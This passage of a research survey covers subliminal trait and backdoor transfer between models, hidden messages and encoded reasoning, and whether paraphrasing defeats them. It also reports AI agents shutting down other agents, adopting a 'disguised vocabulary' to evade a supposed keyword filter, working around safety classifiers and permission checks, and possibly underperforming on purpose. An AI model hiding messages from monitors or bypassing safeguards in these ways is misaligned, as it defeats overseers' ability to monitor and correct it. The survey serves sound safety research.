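In the 2026 study of self- and other-labels, judges assessed selections instead of prose, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. That is the expected result if style causes self-preference, but the experiment had no matching condition in which style was present.

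A convincing test would have a neutral model rewrite every answer, not only the judge's. People or an answer key would be used to check that the rewriting kept the meaning and quality, and a retrained classifier to check that it removed most of the fingerprint. The test would measure Δ before and after rewriting, using equally wrong answers by the judge, its relatives and unrelated models. If Δ fell to zero while the judge still had the same opinions about the answers, the favour must have depended on the wording. None of these experiments meets all those conditions, and none tests whether paraphrase removes favour towards relatives.

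Even a successful result would not solve the problem of shared mistakes. A faithful paraphrase preserves the errors in an answer, and a monitor with the same misconception as the author will accept them in any wording.

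## Traits passed through unrelated data between models with the same base

One model (the teacher) can also influence another (the student) by writing its training data. The student picks up the teacher's visible style even when the two have different base models. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also acquire a teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, such as lists of numbers. Unlike style, preferences mostly fail to transfer through such data unless both models start from the same weights.

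### Owls in lists of numbers

The researchers used a system prompt to make a teacher model love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical request, which contains five three-digit numbers and asks for up to ten more. The researchers kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student model on those answers and the requests that produced them. The student started as the same model as the teacher but never saw the system prompt.

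*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student afterwards named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues also found that traits passed through code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning. When they trained teachers to behave badly in general, students picked up the bad behaviour from the teachers' numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

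Almost any fine-tuning can change a model's stated favourites, according to *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*. Researchers therefore train a control student on data from the same model without the trait. The same post advises against reporting only the traits that transferred. This matters because transfer varies widely between animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found transfer in the open model Qwen2.5 7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

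The size of the effect also depends on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. Students named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all their weights, and 87% of the time when it was limited to the smallest possible LoRA correction, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA, but Feng and colleagues later found that full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when the student had 500,000 lists.

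The 87% is a best case, because Feng and colleagues reported the result at the learning rate that produced the most transfer. When they instead chose the rate at which students best predicted new lists, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred.

Other traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, excluding any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a variant that changed only part of each network. A control student scored 26.6%.

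They also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number lists, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text. A student that saw only the text needed 50 times as many lists and peaked at 17.0%.

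### Why the starting model matters

Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 student and a Llama 3.1 student on the same million lists of numbers, written by a Qwen2.5 model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting once, but a smaller experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap.

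Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer between different bases. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on data from the Qwen teacher that could count letters. Its letter-counting accuracy was 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron was able to learn the task, since direct training on counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

Some related effects cross between model families. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as a fondness for Catholicism, answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove answers that refer to the subject. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between models is possible when the instructions cover such a broad range of topics.

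The filters probably miss some of the meaning. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the supposedly clean answers contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A different judge model rejected about half of a sample of these answers, but only 2% of the other answers. In one setting, students trained on new data filtered by that judge named Catholicism about half as often. Any model can learn from hints like these, whatever its starting weights.

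Traits seem to pass through number lists differently. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the transfer with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They found that a system prompt about loving cats has nearly the same effect as adding one such vector. The vector makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes unrelated choices, including which numbers come next. A student model that learns to reproduce those choices ends up with a similar vector, and so with the same preference.

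The side effects differ between models. Adding a model's own trait vector usually helped it predict number lists it had written with that trait. Adding OLMo 3's vector made OLMo 3 worse at predicting Qwen's lists. The vectors helped in every test between two versions of OLMo 3, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. Related models with different later training may therefore share these side effects, although the tests measured prediction, not transfer to a student model.

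Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning. For instance, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If transfer relied on a meaningful link, the noise should have weakened it, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This suggests that much of the signal depends on accidental connections in the weights, which an unrelated model would not share.

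If that is right, similar writing is a poor guide to whether traits can pass between two models. Suzuki and colleagues found that training runs with different random seeds produce text that is hard to tell apart, but the resulting models may not share the accidental connections. A model and its fine-tune may share most of them even if they write quite differently.

### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models with the same starting weights. Suppose a teacher takes one small training step towards some trait. The student, starting from the same weights, then takes one small step to make its outputs more like the teacher's, on any inputs. By the theorem, the student's step can't point away from the teacher's, so to a first approximation, imitation can't move the student away from the trait.

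If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the reason fits in one line:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

Here Δ_T and Δ_S are the changes in the teacher's and student's weights, η is the student's learning rate, and J gives how much each output the student imitates depends on each weight. J Δ_T is the change in the teacher's outputs. Its square can't be negative, and is zero only if the teacher's step left those outputs unchanged.

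A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. Both weights start at zero. The model's "number" output is *a* + 2*b*, and its "owl" output is 3*a* + *b*.

1. The teacher trains to raise its owl output. The output rises fastest in the direction (3, 1), so a step of 0.1 times that gives *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. The owl output is now 1.0, and the number output has risen to 0.5 as a side effect.
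2. The student sees only the number output and tries to match 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, its step is 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2), which gives *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10.
3. The student's owl output is now 3 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25, although nothing in its training concerned owls.

Now suppose a student from another base has the same number output but an owl output of 3*a* − 2*b*. The same step changes its owl output by 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the student moves slightly away from owls. In a real network, the starting weights determine how each output depends on each weight, so the theorem gives no guarantee when the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's.

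The proof covers only one small step from the shared starting point and, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined longer training in a small network that Cloud and colleagues designed. The network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to recognise digits, and the student is trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

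The student nevertheless recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. Its training steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, though the average alignment was only 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.1% while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, so the improvement had come from this weak alignment adding up over many steps.

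The owl experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions. The teacher's preference comes from a system prompt, so its weights don't change, and the student takes many steps on sampled text instead of matching the teacher's outputs directly. Blank and colleagues' account of steering vectors covers this case better, but it can't yet predict which traits transfer. In their experiments on Qwen2.5, preferences for rabbits and frogs failed to transfer, as their method predicted, yet Feng and colleagues transferred both strongly to the same model after adjusting the training.

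### Looking for the trait in the data

Cloud and colleagues tried to identify the trait by having other language models judge the data and by giving models examples to learn from in context. Hadley and Gultepe report that neither method worked, and they describe the patterns as invisible to human readers too. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers can't match them to a trait better than chance. In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had left some meaningful references in the data.

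The experiments with other base models are good evidence against leftover references as the explanation for number lists. A student with a different base should also learn from such references, but Llama learned very little from the lists that strongly affected Qwen. Hickok's suspicion fits phantom transfer much better, since people and judge models can often identify the preference by reading that data.

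Even when a search finds nothing, the lists must differ statistically from ordinary ones, or a student could learn nothing about the trait from them. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced most of the signal to a few "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving these out of training mostly removes the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

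Newer methods can sometimes recover the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that searches for a prompt to explain the data, and introduces another that examines how the student's weights changed. Hadley and Gultepe found a trace in the direction that training on the data would push the original model's activations, but only when they had used a steering vector to give the teacher its trait. An auditor who has the original model can therefore look for signals that a reader of the text would miss.

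### Whether paraphrasing stops the transfer

The published results on paraphrase seem to conflict, partly because the experiments reworded different things. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found weaker transfer when they paraphrased the student's task prompts so that they no longer matched the teacher's. Hadley and Gultepe make a broader claim, citing the same study as showing that paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. They also report that Cloud and colleagues destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers within each answer.

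Changing the prompt can greatly weaken the transfer even when the data stay the same. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's usual system prompt. The student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under that prompt but only 12.9% under an empty one, close to the 8.9% before training. They changed the prompt after training, whereas Schrodi and colleagues changed it between teacher and student. Both results suggest that the transfer depends on a consistent context.

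Gisler and colleagues found that a teacher model's bias could transfer to a student through paraphrases the teacher had written. They told two copies of GPT-4.1 nano to faithfully reword 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes. One copy had a system prompt about loving a particular animal, and the other, a neutral copy, had no such prompt. A judge model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and filters removed words related to the animal. The researchers then trained students, also GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 paraphrases from each teacher. In another test, the original sentences insulted the biased teacher's favourite animal.

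| Animal | Increase with unrelated sentences | Increase with insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not statistically significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

The increases are relative to students of the neutral teacher. Preference for dolphins and eagles rose about as much when the sentences insulted the animal as when they were unrelated to it, so the content of the sentences can't explain the preference. Gisler and colleagues can't rule out subtle differences in meaning, and they didn't have people check the paraphrases. Blank and colleagues later transferred a preference for tigers to Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way.

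Most of these effects are much smaller than the 48-point effect for owls passed through numbers. A paraphraser has fewer free choices than a model inventing numbers, and the 10,000 examples came from only 1,000 sentences. Feng and colleagues found that students need many different examples rather than repeated ones. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), random numbers and gibberish also transferred a bias better than medical material did.

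These results provide little evidence about the paraphrase defence, in which a trusted model does the rewriting. Gisler and colleagues had the biased teacher rewrite neutral sentences, so the paraphrases contained the teacher's word choices and could carry its trait. A direct test would train a student on a biased teacher's text after a neutral model had rewritten it. The student would share the teacher's base, and the test should compare a rewriter from that base with one from another family.

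Such rewriting would probably weaken a signal that depends on a few exact tokens, because the rewriter replaces many of the teacher's tokens with its own. It would do much less against hints like those in phantom transfer, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. It also doesn't help with number lists, which can't be reworded.

### Training is necessary

In all these experiments, the student acquires the trait because training changes its weights. Reading another instance's message does not change an instance's weights. Models also failed to identify the trait from examples in context, which suggests that reading the data is not enough. Whether instances can exchange hidden messages while they run is a separate question.

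The transfer also does not require a deliberate attempt by the teacher. In many of the animal experiments, the system prompt does tell the model to "imbue" its answers with love for the animal, so the transfer there could have been deliberate. But the teacher that Dubiński and colleagues trained to count letters had no instruction to pass on its skill, and its student still improved. The student does not need to decode a message, because the changes that make it better at predicting the teacher's tokens also bring the trait.

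Two instances of the same model therefore can't pass on traits this way by exchanging messages unless somebody trains a model on those messages. A developer who fine-tuned the same model on them would make this possible, even if every message looked harmless.

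## How much of a hidden message survives paraphrase

Transferring traits through unrelated data requires training, but two running instances that share a hiding scheme could exchange secret messages without training. A common proposal for stopping them is to paraphrase the text they send each other.

Most tests of paraphrasing as a defence are on a single model's written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of harmful plans. A model also rereads its earlier text as it writes, so it could hide a note in its wording and use it a few paragraphs later, which researchers call encoded reasoning. In principle, one instance of a model could pass hidden notes to another in a similar way.

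### Counting the bits that get through

In 2023 Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information remained after rewriting. Each trial had four steps:

1. A program answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A trusted model paraphrases the answer.
3. A second program, which has the hiding scheme, tries to recover the bits from the paraphrase.
4. A judge model rates the answer before and after the paraphrase, to check that neither the hiding nor the rewriting has spoiled it.

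If the message is *n* bits long and the receiver recovers all of it in a fraction *f* of trials, the average number of bits that get through is about

C = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*))

C equals *n* when every message arrives intact, and zero when the receiver does no better than guessing. For a 30-bit message that arrives intact one time in twenty, C is 1.2 bits. The formula treats a partly garbled message as completely lost, which makes C too low, but two other estimates gave similar results.

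Roger and Greenblatt tried six hiding schemes on general requests and mathematics problems. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased them. Before paraphrase, some schemes could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrase, almost all carried fewer than two bits per answer, or about three bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 English words). Three bits are enough to pick one of eight prepared messages. Only the schemes that harmed the answers most carried more than one bit per answer after paraphrase.

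Roger and Greenblatt argue that encoded reasoning would be mostly useless at that rate, because a developer can paraphrase long reasoning at several points to keep hidden information from building up. The argument is weaker for model instances that exchange many messages and keep a record of them. At three bits per kilobyte, a thousand one-kilobyte messages could carry 375 characters of hidden text. An average can also conceal rare successes. Passing 1.2 bits on every attempt gets the same score as passing a complete 30-bit message once in twenty attempts, but the second might be a greater concern for monitoring.

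On mathematics, the paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, although the judge rated how good the explanations looked, not whether the final answers were correct. On general requests, paraphrasing reduced the quality score by 8%. It added about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4, at October 2023 prices, and about 50% to the waiting time.

### Why the paraphraser was the weaker model

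Roger and Greenblatt deliberately chose a weaker paraphraser so that it could not decode a hidden message and reproduce it in the paraphrase. A stronger model might also be able to hide messages itself, in which case nobody could trust it to remove them.

But a weak paraphraser makes mistakes. It may detect that an unusual example could hold a message but fail to find another example that fits. In a computer program, it may be unable to determine whether two steps can be swapped without breaking anything. These problems grow as the gap widens between the best models and the best model that can't hide messages. The figure of three bits per kilobyte is for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and today's models are far more capable.

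A message can also get past a paraphraser by chance. Suppose that the receiver and the paraphraser each notice an *n*-bit message with probability *q*, independently of each other, and that the paraphraser removes whatever it notices. The message gets through when only the receiver notices it, so the average is about

*nq*(1 − *q*)

bits. With 30 bits and *q* at one half, this comes to 7.5 bits. Roger and Greenblatt therefore had another model flag answers that looked suspicious, which ruled out the most blatant scheme. A version of that scheme designed to avoid suspicion still got about two bits through, with only a small loss of quality.

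The formula also suggests that a close relative of the receiver may make a better paraphraser. If the two models detect similar messages, the paraphraser will miss few that the receiver could read. This conflicts with the argument for using a paraphraser that can't read hidden messages at all. The better choice depends on whether the paraphraser can be relied on to remove the messages it detects.

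The six schemes were human-designed programs, some with direct access to a model's word probabilities. If no model can do better than these programs, the results are an upper limit on what a model could hide. Roger and Greenblatt warn that an advanced model with long training might find better methods. They also left out schemes that exploit a particular paraphraser's weaknesses, reasoning that a developer could train the paraphraser to resist them.

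### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Another test looks for hidden information that a model already uses. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, took 10,000 pieces of reasoning that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers on mathematics problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them, following rules that standardised the style. Roger then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If details of wording had helped the original model to reason, the second copy should solve fewer problems.

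The two copies' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, differed by only about 1.4 percentage points. Smaller base models scored much lower overall, but which version they had learned from also made little difference to their scores.

Roger also checked whether the reasoning mattered. Copies trained to answer without reasoning did poorly, as did copies trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. So the benefit came from the content of the reasoning, not from extra computing time alone.

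The small gap does not mean that hidden information contributed at most 1.4 points, because the paraphrase may have removed only some of it. A rough upper limit is

contribution ≤ gap / share of the hidden signal that the paraphrase removed

Roger thought it safe to assume that the paraphrase had removed at least a fifth of any hidden signal, so hidden information could have contributed at most 7 points. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points, so on that assumption most of its benefit came from its visible meaning. A gap of 5 points in a future model would worry him greatly, because by the same calculation hidden information could account for half the benefit. The limit depends heavily on the share assumed to be removed. If the paraphrase removed only a twentieth of the signal, a gap of 1.4 points would allow hidden information to contribute up to 28 points.

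Anthropic has since used the test on newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that training on paraphrased reasoning did not reduce Claude Opus 4.6's performance. The newest result, from April 2026, is for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic took 9,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from a version of the model that had completed most of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased them. The two retrained copies again performed very similarly, both scoring about 86% on Anthropic's internal mathematics test, according to *Section 4b*.

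Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses when it reasons about mathematics. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic says the experiment showed that the model does just as well when a paraphrase replaces its reasoning. This slightly overstates the result, because the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model to write in the paraphrased style and did not replace the reasoning while the model was working.

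A reader of Roger's post suggested a more direct test, replacing the text as the model writes. Roger had tried something similar in an exploratory experiment, but the interruptions seemed to distract the model. Asking it to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered accuracy by 7%. A drop in accuracy would therefore be weak evidence of hidden information unless the model had first learned to work with the interruptions.

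### Why a gap and its absence are both ambiguous

A model might use encoded reasoning and still show no gap. The paraphrase may have left the hidden signal in place, or changed it so consistently that the retrained copy could learn the new version. The copy trained on the original text may also have failed to learn the scheme from a few thousand examples, so neither copy benefited from it. Roger adds that encoded reasoning might have helped a model learn during its original training but not been necessary afterwards.

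A gap can appear even when nothing is hidden. The paraphraser may have dropped or damaged a real step of the argument. Its style may also be harder for the base model to learn, perhaps because such text was rare in the model's pretraining data.

Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrase removes a signal known to be present. They trained a Qwen model to summarise loan applications and, in a separate step, to approve or reject each application from its summary. In this artificial setting, the right decision always depended on which of two groups the applicant belonged to. The summaries signalled the group without naming it, in one of six ways. Before paraphrase, the model made the right decision every time, whereas it could have reached only about 70% accuracy from the applicants' finances alone.

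The researchers then had the original Qwen model paraphrase 1,000 summaries of each kind. They did this once with instructions adapted from Roger's and once with instructions to disrupt every feature that could carry a signal. These are the shares of correct decisions afterwards:

| Where the signal lay | Adapted from Roger's instructions | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first version | 100% | 61% |
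| Formatting, second version | 96% | 74% |
| Choice of words | 84% | 38% |
| Sentence structure | 50% | 52% |
| Content, first version | 100% | 95% |
| Content, second version | 100% | 100% |

The milder paraphrase fully removed only the signal in sentence structure. The aggressive one also weakened the signals in formatting and word choice, but barely affected those in the content, which a faithful paraphrase has to preserve.

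The low scores may exaggerate how much the paraphraser destroyed. The model that made the decisions had learned only from unaltered summaries, like the naive classifiers in the attribution experiments, and might have done better after training on paraphrases. If the two groups were equally common, reversing every decision would have raised accuracy from 38% to 62%, a sign that some information about the group had survived.

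The aggressive paraphrase also damaged the summaries. A judge model flagged changed or lost relevant content in 16% of the cases checked, compared with 3% for the milder paraphrase. In one summary, the aggressive paraphrase relabeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure, making them twelve times too high. When the researchers paraphrased summaries without a hidden signal, a reader's accuracy on applications that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%, because vaguer wording obscured some of the unfavorable details. In the paraphrase-and-retrain test, damage like this could be mistaken for the loss of hidden information.

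These results weaken but don't refute Roger's assumption that a paraphrase removes at least a fifth of any signal, because his paraphraser rewrote mathematics under strict style rules and the six signals were chosen by researchers rather than developed by a model. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that signals carried by the course of the reasoning survive ordinary paraphrase, but that a paraphraser told what to look for removes much of the signal.

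Another reader of Roger's post objected that the paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was related to the model under test and might have recognised and kept a scheme the two shared. Roger agreed that the choice was not ideal, but said he would be very surprised if this had happened. A smaller Claude model had mostly refused to paraphrase such long texts. The objection also applies to the test of Mythos Preview, in which another Claude model did the paraphrasing. Anthropic had started Mythos Preview's training with reasoning written by earlier Claude models, so the two may well have shared habits. Repeating the test with a paraphraser from another developer would show how much this matters.

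The test is also limited to detecting hidden information that helps a model solve mathematics problems. A note meant for another instance would not affect the score, so a model could pass the test and still be able to leave such a note.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues turn their definition of steganography into a measurement. A receiver that may know a hiding scheme and a trusted reader that doesn't both attempt the same task, once with the suspicious text and once without it. The benefit of the text to a reader is

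*I* = score with the text − score without the text

and the steganographic gap is the difference between the two benefits:

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(trusted reader)

Dividing Δ by *I*(receiver) gives the normalised gap, the share of the receiver's benefit that the trusted reader can't get. It is 0 if the text helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

In one experiment, the researchers trained models to keep track of a series of coin flips. One model reasoned in plain language, another used a small private vocabulary, and a third used a larger vocabulary that included the small one. Reading the third model's reasoning raised that model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of the model with the small vocabulary by 37 points. So

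Δ = 52 − 37 = 15 points, and the normalised gap is 15/52 = 0.29.

The normalised gap was 0.92 for the plain-language model, which knew none of the private terms. It was close to zero when the same model was both receiver and trusted reader.

Other methods look for text that differs from innocent text, so they need a reliable sample of innocent text, which nobody has for a model's reasoning. Some hiding schemes also produce text with exactly the same statistics as ordinary output. The steganographic gap can reveal even these schemes, as long as the hidden content changes what the receiver does.

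The gap depends on how much a hidden message matters to the chosen task, whereas Roger and Greenblatt count the message's bits. A single bit can therefore produce a large gap, and a long message produces none if it is irrelevant to the task. In one test, Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer to a math problem, but large when the task was to notice remarks the researchers had inserted about being under evaluation. An auditor who chooses the wrong task can therefore miss a hidden message.

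Not every code produces a gap. The researchers trained another model to write loan summaries whose tone depended on the applicant's nationality, and penalised it for mentioning nationality outright. The trained model and the untrained base model each predicted the loan decision from these summaries with 88% accuracy. The tone carried information, but any capable reader could use it, so it doesn't count as steganography under this definition.

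### Using the gap to train a paraphraser

A paraphraser can close the gap by destroying the hidden information, which removes the receiver's advantage, or by putting it into plain words that the trusted reader also understands. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to put the hidden information in the coin-flip reasoning into plain words, rewarding it for lowering the gap and penalising it when the receiver's answer changed. The gap almost disappeared, and the text remained as useful to the receiver as before. A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for lowering the gap, did not produce this improvement.

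Unlike the defence Roger and Greenblatt described, this one requires the paraphraser to learn to read the code. It would help a monitor more, because it reveals the hidden content instead of removing it. But the task was a toy one with only a few private terms. Training also required a receiver that knew the code and a task on which to measure the gap, and a developer who suspected an unknown scheme might have neither.

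A trusted reader also worked out the meanings of the private vocabulary more often when the researchers made it reason for longer, and the gap shrank.

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write encoded reasoning that contained a secret, then measured how well other models could recover the secret. The gap grew with the amount of fine-tuning for every trusted reader they tried, but it was smaller for readers based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. The closer relatives apparently understood more of the encoded text, perhaps because they had similar habits. The researchers also suggest that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have limited its performance, in which case relatedness would not explain the difference.

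If similar habits are the reason, a close relative of the sender would be a better monitor than an unrelated model of equal ability. It's less clear whether it would also be a better paraphraser. It could expose the messages it understood, as the trained paraphraser did, or carry them into the new wording as part of the meaning. The experiment had one sender and tested only reading, so it can't show which would happen.

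Like the paraphrase-and-retrain test, the gap can mislead in both directions. It is defined by each reader's best possible score, which researchers can only estimate by prompting the models. If they underestimate the trusted reader, they will see a gap where nothing is hidden. If they underestimate the receiver, or the receiver deliberately does badly, they will miss a real gap. A gap may also appear because the trusted reader is less capable, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several trusted readers. A gap that persists even with very capable ones is better evidence of hidden content. The method also misses any message that the receiver acts on only after the test.

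### How well current models hide messages

Models can learn to hide information when trained to. Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 2,000 examples in which the wording of an answer carried a hidden step of reasoning. The model's answers then matched the user's political views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. In two of the six training runs, however, the model failed to learn the scheme properly.

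Training can also produce disguised reasoning unintentionally. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Skaf and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to solve problems while a simple filter checked its reasoning for forbidden terms. The model learned to replace those terms with equivalents that the filter missed. A person could still understand the equivalents fairly easily, so the model had not invented a secret language.

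Without such training, the ability seems limited. Anwar and colleagues conclude from studies published in 2025 that models can reason in simple codes when told to, but do worse as the task becomes more complex. They also show a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that contains strange words. It is unclear whether these were a code or a harmless side effect of training.

Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Mythos Preview measured related skills. In one test, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 4% of the time with long written reasoning, while earlier Claude models had almost never succeeded. In another, it had to keep a password secret while an investigator questioned it. None of the models tested could do this reliably over a long conversation.

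These tests measure how well a model keeps a secret when instructed to, so they provide little evidence about how often a model would hide something of its own accord. Anthropic notes that a secret given in the prompt may be harder to hide than a goal the model acquired in training. The company also couldn't rule out that the model deliberately performed badly.

The training of Mythos Preview may have encouraged some concealment. Because of a technical error, the system that rewarded the model had access to the model's reasoning in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. A model that loses reward for what it writes in its reasoning has an incentive to write something else. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

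A model can also leave reasoning out of its text instead of encoding it. Paraphrase can't prevent this, because the text contains no hidden message to remove. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It found that recent Claude models perform slightly better with meaningless filler text, which gives them more computation without any written steps. Anthropic expects unwritten reasoning to be much weaker than written reasoning, since the model can't build one written step on another.

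Later Claude models may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The contents pages of both documents list tests of these abilities but no repeat of the paraphrase-and-retrain test.

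In at least one reported case, models tried to disguise their language without being instructed to. A comment in the Hacker News discussion *System Card* quotes Anthropic's account of several Mythos 5 agents that were solving mathematics problems and had accidentally been given the same working folder. Some agents shut down others that were using the same resources. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and shutting them down, and they sometimes chose to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic observed this in one instance. The agents were trying to avoid the supposed filter, and the quoted passage does not mention any attempt to send one another hidden messages.

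Anthropic's monitoring of internal use of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term deception or evasion of oversight. It did catch rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These findings are reassuring about concealment that a monitor can detect, but much less so about well-hidden messages, which would look like ordinary text to the monitor.

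## From a surviving fingerprint to a surviving message

Even after paraphrase and surface normalisation, a classifier could still pick the right source out of eight models more than half the time. It is tempting to conclude that a hidden message could survive the same treatment. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. Paraphrase leaves traces of the model that wrote a text.
2. The features that carry those traces could also carry a message of the writer's choosing.
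3. The recipient could read the message after the rewriting.
4. The few bits that get through are enough for two copies to coordinate.

The attribution experiments are direct evidence for the first claim only.

### How much a text reveals about its source

Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, relates a classifier's errors to the information in its data. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) uses it to prove that no method can succeed when the data contain too little information. The inequality also implies that if a classifier makes few errors, the texts must contain at least a certain amount of information about their source.

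One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely models takes three bits, because three such questions narrow eight candidates to four, then two, then one. Suppose a classifier names a model and is wrong with probability *e*. Someone who sees its answer still doesn't know whether it is right. That uncertainty is at most

h(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

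bits. If the answer is wrong, the true source is one of the seven other models, which adds at most log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, in a fraction *e* of cases. Subtracting both from the original uncertainty gives the information in the answer. For *M* equally likely candidates,

*I* ≥ log₂ *M* − h(*e*) − *e* log₂(*M* − 1)

The classifier's only input is the text, so its answer cannot contain more information about the source than the text does, a result known as the data-processing inequality.

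With 81.4% accuracy on eight models, *e* is 0.186 and the formula gives 3 − 0.693 − 0.522 = 1.785 bits. The table shows the results for this and four other accuracies that Modarres and colleagues measured.

| Candidates and text | Accuracy | Bits needed to identify the source | Bits in one text, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight families, original | 81.4% | 3 | 1.78 |
| Eight families, paraphrased | 71.9% | 3 | 1.35 |
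| Eight families, paraphrased and normalised | 55.9% | 3 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, original | 62.1% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, paraphrased and normalised | 54.7% | 1 | 0.006 |

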